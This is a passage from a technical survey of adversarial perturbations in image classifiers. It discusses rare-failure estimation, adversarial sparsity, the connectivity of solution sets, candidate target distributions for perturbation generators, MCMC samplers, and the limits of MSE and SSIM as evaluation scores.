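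Reaching a share of 2 in $10^{27}$ takes 27 rounds. The first 26 each contribute a factor of one tenth, and the last contributes a factor of one fifth. With 1,000 steps per copy, that is about 270 million runs of the network.

Webb and colleagues checked the method against formal verification, which had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail for a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws found no failures for 8 of the 172. Splitting found failures for all of them, typically in 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

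There is no such check for rarer failures in image classifiers. *SCARCE* (2026), a more recent estimator, has the same limit because it takes its ground truth from a million random perturbations per MNIST image, too few to measure failure rates much below one in a million.

An estimate of zero also does not mean that the set is empty. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues treated any share below $e^{-250}$ as zero. Sutton and colleagues' bound implies that, in 3,072 dimensions, a flat decision boundary cuts off less than $e^{-268}$ of an $\ell_2$ ball when its distance from the center is 0.4 times the radius. The estimate would then be zero for an image that a single gradient step could push across the boundary. Webb and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend their measure for failures that arise by chance. They write that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more against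 a capable attacker.

If the random walks are long enough, the perturbations that survive the last round are also approximately a uniform sample from the solution set. But if the set is in several pieces, a small piece can lose all its copies in an early round, and a walk with short steps may never get back to it.

### Adversarial sparsity

Adversarial accuracy, the usual measure of robustness, is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a strong attack. It is the same whether an image has one working perturbation or trillions. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) proposes adversarial sparsity, which measures how large a random part of the set of allowed perturbations must be before it contains one that works.

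For an $\ell_2$ budget, they pick a random direction $u$ and consider the perturbations of full length $\epsilon$ within some angle of it. The smallest angle at which this cap contains a solution, averaged over random directions, is the sparsity:

$$\mathrm{AS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\min\big\{\text{angle}(u,\delta) : \delta \in A(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\big\}\Big].$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the calculation starts from a random corner of the budget, where every pixel value moves by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and puts the pixel values in a random order. Sparsity is the average number of values, taken in that order, that an attacker must be free to reset before some setting of them fools the model. In both versions, higher sparsity means solutions are harder to find.

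Olivier and Raj estimate it by restricting PGD to part of the budget and searching for the smallest part in which PGD succeeds. They use 100 random directions per image. If PGD misses a solution, the estimate is too high.

In the linear example, the solutions form a cap that extends 78.5 degrees from the gradient. A random direction is about 90 degrees from the gradient, so it is only about 11.5 degrees (0.20 radians) from the nearest solution. Olivier and Raj measured 0.180 radians for an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A random perturbation can therefore be within a small angle of a solution and still have almost no chance of being one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews theorems based on similar geometry, in which most correctly classified images lie close to the region of errors.

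The link between sparsity and the number of solutions requires an assumption about where the solutions are. Suppose that $k$ of them are scattered independently and uniformly over the $2^d$ corners of an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Freeing $m$ pixel values opens up $2^m$ corners, so all $k$ solutions lie elsewhere with probability $(1 - 2^{m-d})^k$. Adding this up over $m$ gives the expected sparsity, and Olivier and Raj prove that

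$$\frac{d - \log_2 k}{4} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AS}] \;\le\; d - \log_2 k + 1.6.$$

Roughly speaking, each doubling of the number of solutions lowers the sparsity by one pixel value.

This link can fail completely when solutions cluster. Olivier and Raj describe a model that fails whenever one particular pixel value increases. Half of all corners are then solutions, and if they were scattered, the sparsity would be about 1. But half of the random starting corners already work, and the other half need an average of 1,536 values freed before the right one is among them, so the sparsity is 768. The highest sparsity they measured for any CIFAR-10 model was 277.

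Subject to that caution, sparsity can distinguish between models with the same adversarial accuracy. Olivier and Raj compared versions of ResNet-18 that all had an adversarial accuracy of zero. The plain version had an $\ell_\infty$ sparsity of 56.8. Compressing the input as a JPEG, a defence that stronger attacks had already broken, raised it to 80.9. Training on RICAP images, which are patchworks of several pictures, raised it to 105. RICAP also raised the $\ell_2$ sparsity, from 0.180 to 0.272, but JPEG compression lowered it to 0.161. So JPEG compression seems to remove some $\ell_\infty$ solutions without making the model more robust in general.

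Comparisons between robust models are harder to interpret because Olivier and Raj compute sparsity only on images where the attack succeeds, and those images differ from model to model. Two large networks with nearly equal $\ell_2$ adversarial accuracies (80.5% and 80.4%) had sparsities of 0.590 and 0.545, a gap well above the sampling error of about 0.002. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the most accurate model (65.83%) had a sparsity of 202, and a much weaker one (47.19%) had 277. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images with few solutions, which leaves the ones with many.

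### Paths between solutions

A set is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its members. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss drops between PGD solutions. The label can stay wrong along an entire path even as the loss falls, so this drop does not show a gap in the solution set.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, looked for such paths directly. They ran PGD twice on an image from different random starts and joined the two results, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, with a quadratic Bézier curve:

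$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\,\delta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\delta_c + t^2\,\delta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The control point $\delta_c$ bends the curve. It starts halfway between the two ends, and 30 gradient steps move it to raise the loss along the curve. Any point outside the budget is projected back into it. Finally, 50 evenly spaced points between the ends are tested.

With 25 cases for each norm, every tested point on the curves fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets, as did 99.9% under an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. On an ImageNet vision transformer, 100% did under all three. For single images, curves had almost no advantage over straight lines, although Kim and colleagues stress that advantage. On ImageNet, 100% of the tested points on straight lines fooled the model under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, and 97.6% did under $\ell_1$.

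The curves made a difference when the same path had to work for two images, with each end a perturbation computed for only one of them. On ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$, when both images came from the same class, 98.9% of the points on a curve fooled the classifier on both, compared with 35.0% on a straight line. This does not show that the perturbations that work for both images form a connected set, because an end computed for one image may not work for the other, and so may lie outside that set.

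The single-image result is better evidence, but it covers only pictures of cats. Any wrong label counted as success, so a path could start at a perturbation that gives "dog" and end at one that gives "frog". A sample of 25 pairs can also miss a small separate piece. If 6% of PGD runs ended in one, all 25 pairs would still come from the same piece about one time in 20. Both ends of each path also came from PGD, so solutions that PGD rarely finds had almost no chance to appear.

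Kim and colleagues also offer an explanation, which they present as intuition rather than proof. A network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, is linear within each of many small regions. Two solutions in the same region with the same wrong label can be joined by a straight line of solutions. Neighbouring regions share a face, and if a point on that face is misclassified, points just to either side usually are too. A chain of such steps could extend a long way, but the argument doesn't guarantee that it links any two given solutions.

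### Connected decision regions

There is more evidence about decision regions, which are much larger sets. A decision region contains every input that the classifier gives a particular label, however far it is from any given photograph. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) examined whether such a region is one large piece or many fragments by searching for chains of straight segments that stay inside it. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ships stayed in the "ship" region. The other 11% left it, so the region is not convex, but chains of straight lines inside the region connected every pair. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) also found pairs that only a curved path could join, and left open whether a path exists for every pair.

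*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, a network can have a disconnected decision region only if it has a layer wider than its input.

In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the loss stay below 0.001 along the whole path. They took two images that GoogLeNet confidently put in the same class, found the point of highest loss on the line between them, and adjusted that point until its loss was low. If the loss was still high anywhere on the two new segments, they repeated the process. They found a path for every pair they tried.

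Some of the pairs included an adversarial image, such as a revolver altered to be classified as a golf ball. The paths for these pairs needed more bends than those between two real images. Across 5,000 pairs of each kind, the highest loss on the straight line averaged 5.82 between a real and an adversarial image and 2.27 between two real ones. However, the paths were not limited to a perturbation budget, and they connected quite different images.

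Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that in high dimensions almost any two inputs with similar outputs are connected, even in an untrained network. Their argument uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells link up into long paths. They divide the input space into tiny cubes and treat the network's output in each cube as an independent random draw. Real networks give similar outputs for neighbouring inputs, so the independence assumption is false, which is why they call the result a conjecture. They did find low-loss paths in an untrained ResNet-18.

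A connected region can still have holes. It is simply connected if every closed loop inside it can be filled by a surface that also stays inside. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, built loops through four images with the same predicted label and tried to fill each loop with a mesh. Where a patch of the mesh contained a different label, they split it into smaller patches and moved the new corners back into the region. They stopped splitting a patch once its width was at most 0.5, where 1 means a change of one 8-bit step at every pixel value.

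The procedure filled all 6,000 loops across six ImageNet classifiers and all 2,000 loops in trained CIFAR-100 networks. It filled only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights, whose scores had been adjusted so that they predicted more than one class. Swaminathan and Akgün also tested it on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but wrongly succeeded when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less.

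That resolution is too coarse to show the structure within a small budget. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.5 is about a third of a grey level on this scale, so a pocket of adversarial images could fit between the corners of an accepted patch.

### From a decision region to a small budget

Even if the decision regions are connected, the solution set may not be. The targeted set $A_t(x)$ is the part of the region for $t$ that lies within the budget around $x$. If that region is shaped like a horseshoe and only its two tips lie within the budget, $A_t(x)$ has two separate pieces. This could not happen if the region were convex, but the lines that left the "ship" region show that not all real regions are convex.

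The untargeted set $A(x)$ can be disconnected even when every region is convex, but it doesn't have to be. For the dog photograph, suppose that in a linear model a component of $0.2\epsilon$ in one direction is enough to give "cat", and a component of $0.2\epsilon$ in a perpendicular direction is enough to give "sofa". A perturbation with $0.5\epsilon$ in both directions is within the $\ell_2$ budget and passes both thresholds. It connects the two families, so $A(x)$ is connected.

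If the budget is cut to a quarter, each threshold is 0.8 of the new budget, and a perturbation that passes both must be at least 1.13 times as long as the new budget. The two families no longer meet, so $A(x)$ is in two pieces, although the model and its decision regions have not changed. If the "cat" and "sofa" directions were opposite, the two families would be separate at any budget.

### Counting modes in a connected set

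Researchers often describe a generator's failures in terms of modes, but the word has several meanings. Kim and colleagues use it for the separate solutions that PGD finds, while Vrabel and colleagues use it for any single input with a low loss. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a probability density, and a uniform distribution over a connected solution set has no separate peaks to count.

If $A(x)$ for some CIFAR-10 image is connected, the number of modes still depends on how they are defined. Counting connected pieces gives one mode, and grouping solutions by wrong label gives at most nine. Grouping them by the loss peak that PGD reaches could give nearly 100,000, since the 100,000 runs that Mądry and colleagues made on one image ended about as far apart as random points. Grouping a sample of solutions by distance can give any number from one to the sample size, depending on the cut-off.

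A generator whose outputs produce all nine wrong labels has found every mode if each label counts as one, but it may have missed nearly all of them if each loss peak counts as one. A claim that a generator covers "all the modes" or suffers from mode collapse therefore needs a stated rule for grouping solutions. If the rule is to count connected pieces, the claim also needs a stated budget, because the same model can have one piece at one budget and two at another.

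## What "the distribution of solutions" can mean

Calibration needs a target distribution, and the solution set does not define one. Researchers often write as if each model and image determined a single distribution of adversarial perturbations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, describe their samples as depicting "the true underlying distribution". Dong and colleagues write that the underlying distributions are still unknown. Mopuri and colleagues use "distribution" in *NAG* to refer to a set.

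### Why the set does not supply the weights

The pass-or-fail test determines which perturbations belong to $A(x)$, but a probability distribution also needs a weight for every part of the set, with the weights adding up to 1. Two distributions can include the same perturbations but differ in how often each occurs, like the even split and the 99-to-1 split between "cat" and "sofa" perturbations in the earlier example. Testing more perturbations would not show which split is right, because both are consistent with every result, so the weights have to come from something other than the test.

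Generative models of photographs do not have this problem, because people took the photographs and the frequencies in the collection are evidence about the process that produced them. Perturbations have no such process behind them unless somebody records real attacks, and the frequencies would then depend on the attackers as well as the classifier.

### Uniform weights

One might reply that no extra information is needed if we treat all solutions alike. The target is then the uniform distribution,

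$$p(\delta) = \frac{1}{\operatorname{vol}(A(x))} \quad \text{for } \delta \in A(x),$$

and zero elsewhere. This is a sensible target for someone who wants to know what a typical failure within the budget looks like. But "alike" here means equal probability for equal volume, and volume depends on the norm and the coordinates.

On CIFAR-10, a uniform draw from the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$ has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.0, twice the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and the length hardly varies between draws. Uniform draws from one budget therefore almost never resemble uniform draws from the other. Under either norm, nearly all the volume is close to the edge of the budget. In the linear model, fewer than 4 in $10^{14}$ uniform draws from the solution set would have a norm below 99% of the budget, so the smallest working perturbations would almost never appear.

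The effect of the coordinates is just as large. An image file stores each pixel value on a scale that is not proportional to light. The light intensity is roughly the square of the stored value. A distribution that is uniform in light intensity has, on the stored scale, a density proportional to

$$\prod_i (x_i + \delta_i),$$

which favours brighter pixels.

Suppose every stored value in a grey image is 0.3 and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is $8/255$. One family of solutions raises 100 of the values, a second family lowers the same 100, and the other values are free. On the stored scale the two families have equal volume, so a uniform distribution splits 50/50 between them. On the intensity scale, each raised value has about 1.11 times as much room as a lowered one. Over 100 values, this gives the first family about 35,000 times the volume of the second, so a distribution that is uniform on that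 scale almost never produces a member of the second family.

Either scale is reasonable. The stored values are convenient because the classifier receives them, while light intensity is closer to the physics. A scale based on human vision would give a third uniform distribution. A uniform target is therefore an assumption, and it needs a stated norm and scale.

### From the worst case to loss weights

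Attackers and defenders usually care more about some solutions than others, and the loss $L(\delta)$ at $x + \delta$ is an obvious source of weights. A generator trained only for a high expected loss can do no better than always return the perturbation with the highest loss, because an average cannot exceed the largest value.

Dong and colleagues prevent this collapse by adding the entropy $H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_p[\log p]$, so that the training objective becomes

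$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[L] + T\,H(p).$$

They call the constant $\lambda$. The letter $T$, for temperature, is standard in statistical physics. To find the best $p$, define the loss-weighted distribution over the budget $S$:

$$p_T(\delta) = \frac{e^{L(\delta)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int_S e^{L(\delta)/T}\, d\delta.$$

Taking logarithms gives $L = T \log p_T + T \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

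$$J(p) = T \log Z - T\,\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log \frac{p}{p_T}\right].$$

The expectation on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $p_T$. It is zero when $p = p_T$ and positive otherwise, so $p_T$ is the unique best choice. A high temperature makes $p_T$ nearly uniform over the budget, and a temperature close to zero concentrates it on the perturbations with the highest loss. With cross-entropy loss and $T = 1$, halving the probability of the correct label doubles a perturbation's weight.

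Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, start by assuming that adversarial inputs follow the same exponential form, with $\beta$ in place of $1/T$. Researchers who generate test prompts for language models make a similar choice when they train a generator to produce each prompt with probability proportional to a reward.

The distribution $p_T$ covers the whole budget, including perturbations that do not work, and in high dimensions this matters a great deal. In the earlier flat-boundary example, the solutions filled at most 2 parts in $10^{27}$ of the space. Suppose that every solution had a loss 4 higher than every failure. At $T = 1$ each solution would have $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of a failure, and almost every draw would still be a failure. The temperature would have to fall to about 0.065 before half the draws worked.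 A target over solutions alone needs an explicit restriction:

$$p(\delta) \propto e^{L(\delta)/T} \quad \text{for } \delta \in A(x), \qquad p(\delta) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Dong and colleagues set $T$ to 0.01, which would be low enough in this example. They also tried values from 0 to 1 and found that more entropy generally made the classifier more robust, up to a point. Choosing $T$ by robustness is a good way to set up training, but it is not evidence that perturbations occur with the frequencies that $T$ implies.

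Even with $T$ fixed, a generator can score close to the optimum and still leave out part of the target. If it reproduces $p_T$ except that it never samples from a region with probability $q$, the objective falls by only $-T \log(1-q)$. At $T = 0.01$, missing a tenth of the target lowers the objective by about 0.001.

The generator's form may also keep it from reaching $p_T$. In one version of the method, Dong and colleagues draw each pixel value independently, so the distribution cannot capture a rule such as "raise both of these values or lower both". Another version, which feeds random numbers through a network, is more flexible, but its entropy cannot be calculated exactly, so they train it on a lower bound of the entropy.

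### Robey's truncated loss

A different penalty on concentration leads to different weights. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, also starts from the aim of maximising expected loss, but considers only distributions with a density whose square has a finite integral. The proof appeared earlier, when Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, put a cap on that integral:

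$$\int_S p(\delta)^2\, d\delta \le c.$$

The integral is smallest for the uniform distribution and grows as the density becomes more concentrated. With one multiplier for the cap and another to make the probabilities add up to 1, the problem separates into an independent choice of $p(\delta)$ at each point, namely the value that maximises

$$L(\delta)\,p(\delta) - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,p(\delta)^2 - b\,p(\delta).$$

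Setting the derivative to zero, and ruling out negative densities, gives

$$p^*(\delta) = \frac{\max(L(\delta) - b,\; 0)}{\kappa}.$$

Perturbations with a loss below the cut-off $b$ never appear. Above $b$, the density rises linearly with the loss, whereas the entropy term would make it rise exponentially. If $b = 0$, the density is proportional to the loss. As the cap loosens, the cut-off rises towards the maximum loss and the distribution concentrates around the perturbation with the highest loss.

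Robey calls this distribution optimal, but it is optimal only for a given cap. Without a cap, a loss surface with a single highest point has no best density, because a narrower density around that point always gives a higher average loss. The spread of the optimal distribution therefore comes from the cap, not from the classifier.

### Weights for closeness

Other researchers replace the hard limit on size with a preference for staying close to the original image. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, describe a targeted attack on an image $x$ as sampling from a product of two factors:

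$$p(x') \propto e^{-a f(x', t)} \cdot e^{-D(x, x')}.$$

The function $f$ is small when the classifier assigns $x'$ to the target class $t$, so the first factor favours such images, and the constant $a$ sets how strongly. The second factor favours images close to $x$. It is a Laplace distribution if the distance $D$ is the $\ell_1$ norm and a Gaussian if $D$ is the squared $\ell_2$ norm.

The formula comes from a 2024 paper by Zhang and others, which also let a generative model centred on the original image define closeness by meaning instead of pixel values. The 2025 paper replaces the single image with a concept, such as one particular corgi in any pose or setting.

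A preference for closeness constrains distance much less than a budget does. The Gaussian factor $e^{-\|x'-x\|_2^2}$ is highest at the original image, but if we ignore the limits on pixel values, a typical draw in 3,072 dimensions is about 39 units away. To reduce that typical distance to the usual budget of 0.5, we would have to multiply the squared distance in the exponent by about 6,000. The concept-based attack produces new pictures, most of which would lie outside $A_t(x)$ for any ordinary budget.

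Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 26 concepts and 30 target classes. It fooled a ResNet-50 in 97.82% of the 780 cases, compared with 59.23% for the single-image version. For each case they drew ten samples and kept the one in which the target class ranked highest, breaking ties by the target's probability. Because of this selection, the images they kept do not follow the product distribution even if the ten samples did. The success rates therefore measure how well the procedure finds one good example, not how well it reproduces that distribution.

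### Monte Carlo samplers

A formula for the weights does not by itself produce samples, because the normalising constant $Z$ is an integral over thousands of dimensions. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample without computing $Z$. They take a random walk whose long-run frequencies match the target distribution, and each step needs only density ratios or gradients of the log density, which do not depend on $Z$.

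The simplest gradient-based method is Langevin sampling. Each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\,\nabla \log p(\delta) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise. For the loss-weighted target, $\nabla \log p$ is $\nabla L / T$, so the sampler resembles a gradient attack with noise at every step. The gradient pulls the walk towards high losses and the noise keeps it from settling on one peak.

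The balance between the two determines the target distribution. Jagatap and colleagues multiply the noise by an adjustable factor and state that the samples converge to their chosen distribution, but this is true only if the factor is 1. Halving the noise divides the temperature by four and so changes which perturbations the sampler favours.

Robey uses a sampler closer to PGD:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\Big(\delta + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla \log L(\delta) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi\big)\Big).$$

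Here $\xi$ is Laplace noise, and $T$ only scales the noise. With $T = 0$, one step is the fast gradient sign method and several steps are PGD. The cut-off $b$ and the scale $\kappa$ of the optimal distribution are unknown in practice, so Robey aims for the simpler density proportional to the loss.

The sampler may not reach even this simpler target. In the flat-boundary example, solutions would need about $5 \times 10^{26}$ times the loss of failures to make up half the draws. Exact samples from a density proportional to the loss would look like random noise and almost never fool the model. Yet Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the sampler's perturbations and reached up to 51.7% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 48.1% for ordinary PGD training. Training on near-random noise would be unlikely to produce that result. The sampler probably works well because it behaves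 like a noisy attack.

The theory allows for this. Robey omits the accept-or-reject step that would correct the sampler's errors, and relies on a result for log-concave densities, which cannot dip between two high points. Mądry and colleagues found such dips in the loss between PGD solutions.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes longer moves. It treats the perturbation as the position of a puck that slides without friction over a landscape with height $U = -\log p$. Each round gives the puck a random momentum $v$, then alternates small updates: the slope changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the position. Exact motion would conserve the total energy $E = U + \tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|_2^2$. The small steps introduce errors, so the method accepts the new position with probability

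$$\min\big(1,\; e^{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}}\big)$$

and otherwise stays where it was.

Wang and colleagues apply this idea to attacks. They define the target distribution as the classifier's likelihood for the correct label times a uniform distribution over the budget. Taken literally, this would favour perturbations that the classifier still labels correctly. But their algorithm increases the loss, so they presumably intended to weight perturbations within the budget by $e^{L}$, which is the loss-weighted form at $T = 1$.

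Their algorithm also departs from the standard method by setting the momentum to zero at the start of each round instead of drawing it at random, so the accept-or-reject decision is the only source of chance. The main attack experiments used only two rounds of 50 steps. The usual guarantee about long-run frequencies does not cover this procedure.

The attack is strong. Perturbations it computed on one CIFAR-10 network fooled another 78.37% of the time, compared with 76.55% for PGD with momentum. But these rates don't measure how varied the perturbations are. When Wang and colleagues plotted 500 samples for one image, all 500 belonged to a single category, even though any wrong label would have counted as success.

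### Whatever an attack happens to produce

Any attack with a random start also defines a distribution. If PGD starts uniformly within the budget, the probability that it ends in a region $R$ is

$$\Pr(R) = \frac{\operatorname{vol}\{\delta^0 \in S : \mathrm{PGD}(\delta^0) \in R\}}{\operatorname{vol}(S)}.$$

A region's weight therefore depends on how many starting points lead into it. The region's volume and loss affect its weight only indirectly. Changing the step size or the number of steps can also change the weights.

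PGD's outputs also don't look like uniform draws from the solution set. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, if the gradient for a pixel value keeps the same sign for long enough, PGD ends up changing that value by exactly $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. A uniform draw has zero probability of containing such a change.

Comparisons between samplers confirm that the procedure affects which solutions are found. Dong and colleagues measured an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.56 between PGD solutions for the same image and 1.95 between samples from their learned distribution. They conclude that PGD's solutions are concentrated, but if the test used their CIFAR budget of $8/255$, uniformly random points would be only about 1.42 apart, so 1.56 is not evidence of a tight cluster. Robey and colleagues projected perturbations onto the two directions in which MNIST images vary most. Their sampler's perturbations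 varied much less along the second direction than those from PGD or the one-step attack. Neither comparison shows which sampler is right, because neither includes an agreed target distribution.

An attack's distribution can still be a reasonable target for a defender preparing for that attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* sets out the assumptions this requires. It describes the attacker as a source of random corruption and turns PGD into an explicit distribution by assigning probabilities to its settings or adding noise to its output. A defender who is unsure which attack to expect can combine several in a mixture. The weights express the defender's beliefs about the attacker, and evidence about real attackers could change them.

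### One solution set, several targets

Suppose a solution set has two regions. The larger holds 90% of the volume and has a loss of 2 throughout, and the smaller holds 10% and has a loss of 4. At $T = 1$, the loss-weighted target gives the regions weights of $0.9\,e^2 \approx 6.65$ and $0.1\,e^4 \approx 5.46$, or about 55% and 45% of the probability. The other targets divide the probability differently.

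| Target distribution | Larger region (loss 2) | Smaller region (loss 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90% | 10% |
| Proportional to the loss | 82% | 18% |
| Truncated loss with cut-off 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Loss-weighted, $T = 1$ | 55% | 45% |
| Loss-weighted, $T = 0.5$ | 14% | 86% |
| Worst case | 0% | 100% |

A generator that splits its output 55/45 is correct for the loss-weighted target at $T = 1$. Under the uniform target, it visits the smaller region four and a half times as often as it should, and under the worst-case target, more than half of its output is in the wrong region. Its perturbations all work whichever target is used, so a validity check cannot show which target the generator matches. A calibration test can, but only after the tester has chosen a target from the table.

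The average loss cannot replace that choice. It is 2.2 for the uniform target, 2.9 for the loss-weighted target at $T = 1$, and 4 for the worst case. If researchers ranked generators by average loss, one that returned a single perturbation from the smaller region would come first.

The table has no row for PGD because the volumes and losses do not determine its split. If 70% of random starts lead into the smaller region, PGD gives a 30/70 split, and a generator trained to imitate PGD's output would learn that split.

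## What MSE and SSIM reveal about a set of perturbations

Mean squared error (MSE) and the structural similarity index (SSIM) are standard scores for comparing one pair of images at a time. Neither depends on the classifier or the target distribution, so on their own they cannot show that a perturbation works or that a generator produces each kind of perturbation as often as it should.

### The two formulas

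For two images or perturbations $a$ and $b$ with $d$ values each,

$$\mathrm{MSE}(a,b) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(a_i - b_i)^2 = \frac{\|a-b\|_2^2}{d}.$$

The numbers in this section use the 0–255 pixel scale, on which the usual CIFAR-10 budget of $8/255$ becomes $\epsilon = 8$.

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM to predict how people judge the quality of a distorted image. It compares small patches. Around each pixel, an 11-by-11 window that gives the central pixels most weight supplies the two means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, the variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$. The score for that window is

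$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab} + C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2},$$

and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern together. Identical images score 1. A negative score usually means that one pattern is roughly the reverse of the other.

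The standard constants are $C_1 = (0.01 \times 255)^2 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$. They keep the fractions stable when the denominators are close to zero. Wang and colleagues call these values somewhat arbitrary and found that they made little difference in experiments on photographs. The variances of photographs are usually far larger than the constants, but the variance of a faint perturbation can be smaller than $C_2$.

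Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, use an identity that connects the two measures. The second factor of SSIM equals

$$1 - \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\sigma_{ab}}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}.$$

The numerator is the MSE between the two patches after subtracting each patch's mean. SSIM therefore divides a local MSE by the local contrast, so the same error lowers SSIM much more in a clear sky than in a patch of grass.

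Over a whole image, the two measures can disagree widely. Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in several ways, each with an MSE of 210 from the original. A uniformly brightened version had an SSIM of 0.99 and a heavily compressed one had 0.69. They then fixed the MSE at 2,500 and searched for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM, finding values of 0.93 and −0.54.

### Visibility of the change

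Researchers use MSE and SSIM for three kinds of comparison. Comparing a perturbed image with the clean one measures how visible the change is. Comparing a generator's output with one reference perturbation measures accuracy, but only in reproducing that reference. Comparing the outputs with one another measures diversity. A low MSE or high SSIM suggests a less visible change in the first case but less diversity in the third, so a reported score is hard to interpret without knowing which images were compared.

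The MSE between $x$ and $x + \delta$ is $\|\delta\|_2^2/d$, so it depends only on the perturbation's size. A perturbation that changes every value by exactly 8 has an MSE of 64, whatever its pattern and whether or not it fools the classifier. SSIM, which was designed to measure visibility, also depends on where the change falls. Hameed and György show two adversarial versions of a handwritten 3 whose $\ell_2$ distances from the original are 2.69 and 2.67 on the 0–1 scale. The first, with an SSIM of 0.39, is nearly unrecognisable, while a person can still easily read the second, which has an SSIM of 0.58.

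However, SSIM doesn't always match what people see. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) points out that brightening a black image by two grey levels is hard to notice but lowers the score a lot. The formula gives 0.62 for this change, but almost 1 for the same change to a white image. Many implementations also convert colour images to grey first, so raising the red value of every pixel by 8 and lowering the green value by about 4 barely changes the score.

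An attacker can also exploit the similarity measure. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) collected pairs of distorted images in which people unanimously judged one image to be closer to the original. By adding imperceptible perturbations to that image, they could make every similarity metric they tested score the other image as closer. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of similarity when the attack was optimised to achieve it.

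Even a reliable visibility score would reveal little about which perturbations a method finds. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) trained a network to identify the attack behind a perturbation. The 17 classes came from five attacks, four of them at four budgets each. Given only the perturbations, the network classified 99.4% of them correctly.

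To check whether differences in image quality could explain why a trained network can tell attacks apart, one study plotted MSE against SSIM for each attacked image, compared with its clean original. The plot showed no obvious grouping by attack. MSE must still carry some information about the perturbation budget, since a one-step attack has an MSE near 64 at $\epsilon = 8$ and near 16 at $\epsilon = 4$. But two generators could match on both MSE and SSIM and still produce perturbations that a trained network separates almost perfectly.

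### Accuracy against one reference

Suppose a tester has one working perturbation for an image, perhaps from a PGD run, and scores a generator by its distance from that reference. Attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ budget often push most values to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so consider two perturbations whose values are all of this kind. Each has a squared length of $d\epsilon^2$. Expanding the square gives

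$$\mathrm{MSE}(a,b) = \frac{\|a\|_2^2 + \|b\|_2^2 - 2\,a \cdot b}{d} = 2\epsilon^2\,(1 - \cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. At $\epsilon = 8$, the MSE is 0 for identical perturbations, 128 for orthogonal ones and 256 for opposite ones.

The PGD solutions that Mądry and colleagues found for a single image were nearly orthogonal. If the target distribution consists of solutions like these, a generator that samples from it perfectly will typically have an MSE of about 128 against any one reference. An all-zero output, which leaves the image unchanged, has a lower MSE of 64 because it differs from the reference by exactly 8 at every value. To beat it, a perturbation whose values are all ±8 must agree with the reference at more than three quarters of the pixel values.

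SSIM has the same flaw. If every patch of both perturbations has zero mean, the blank output scores $58.5/(64 + 58.5) \approx 0.48$ against the reference, and an orthogonal solution scores 0.31.

### Why training on MSE produces an average

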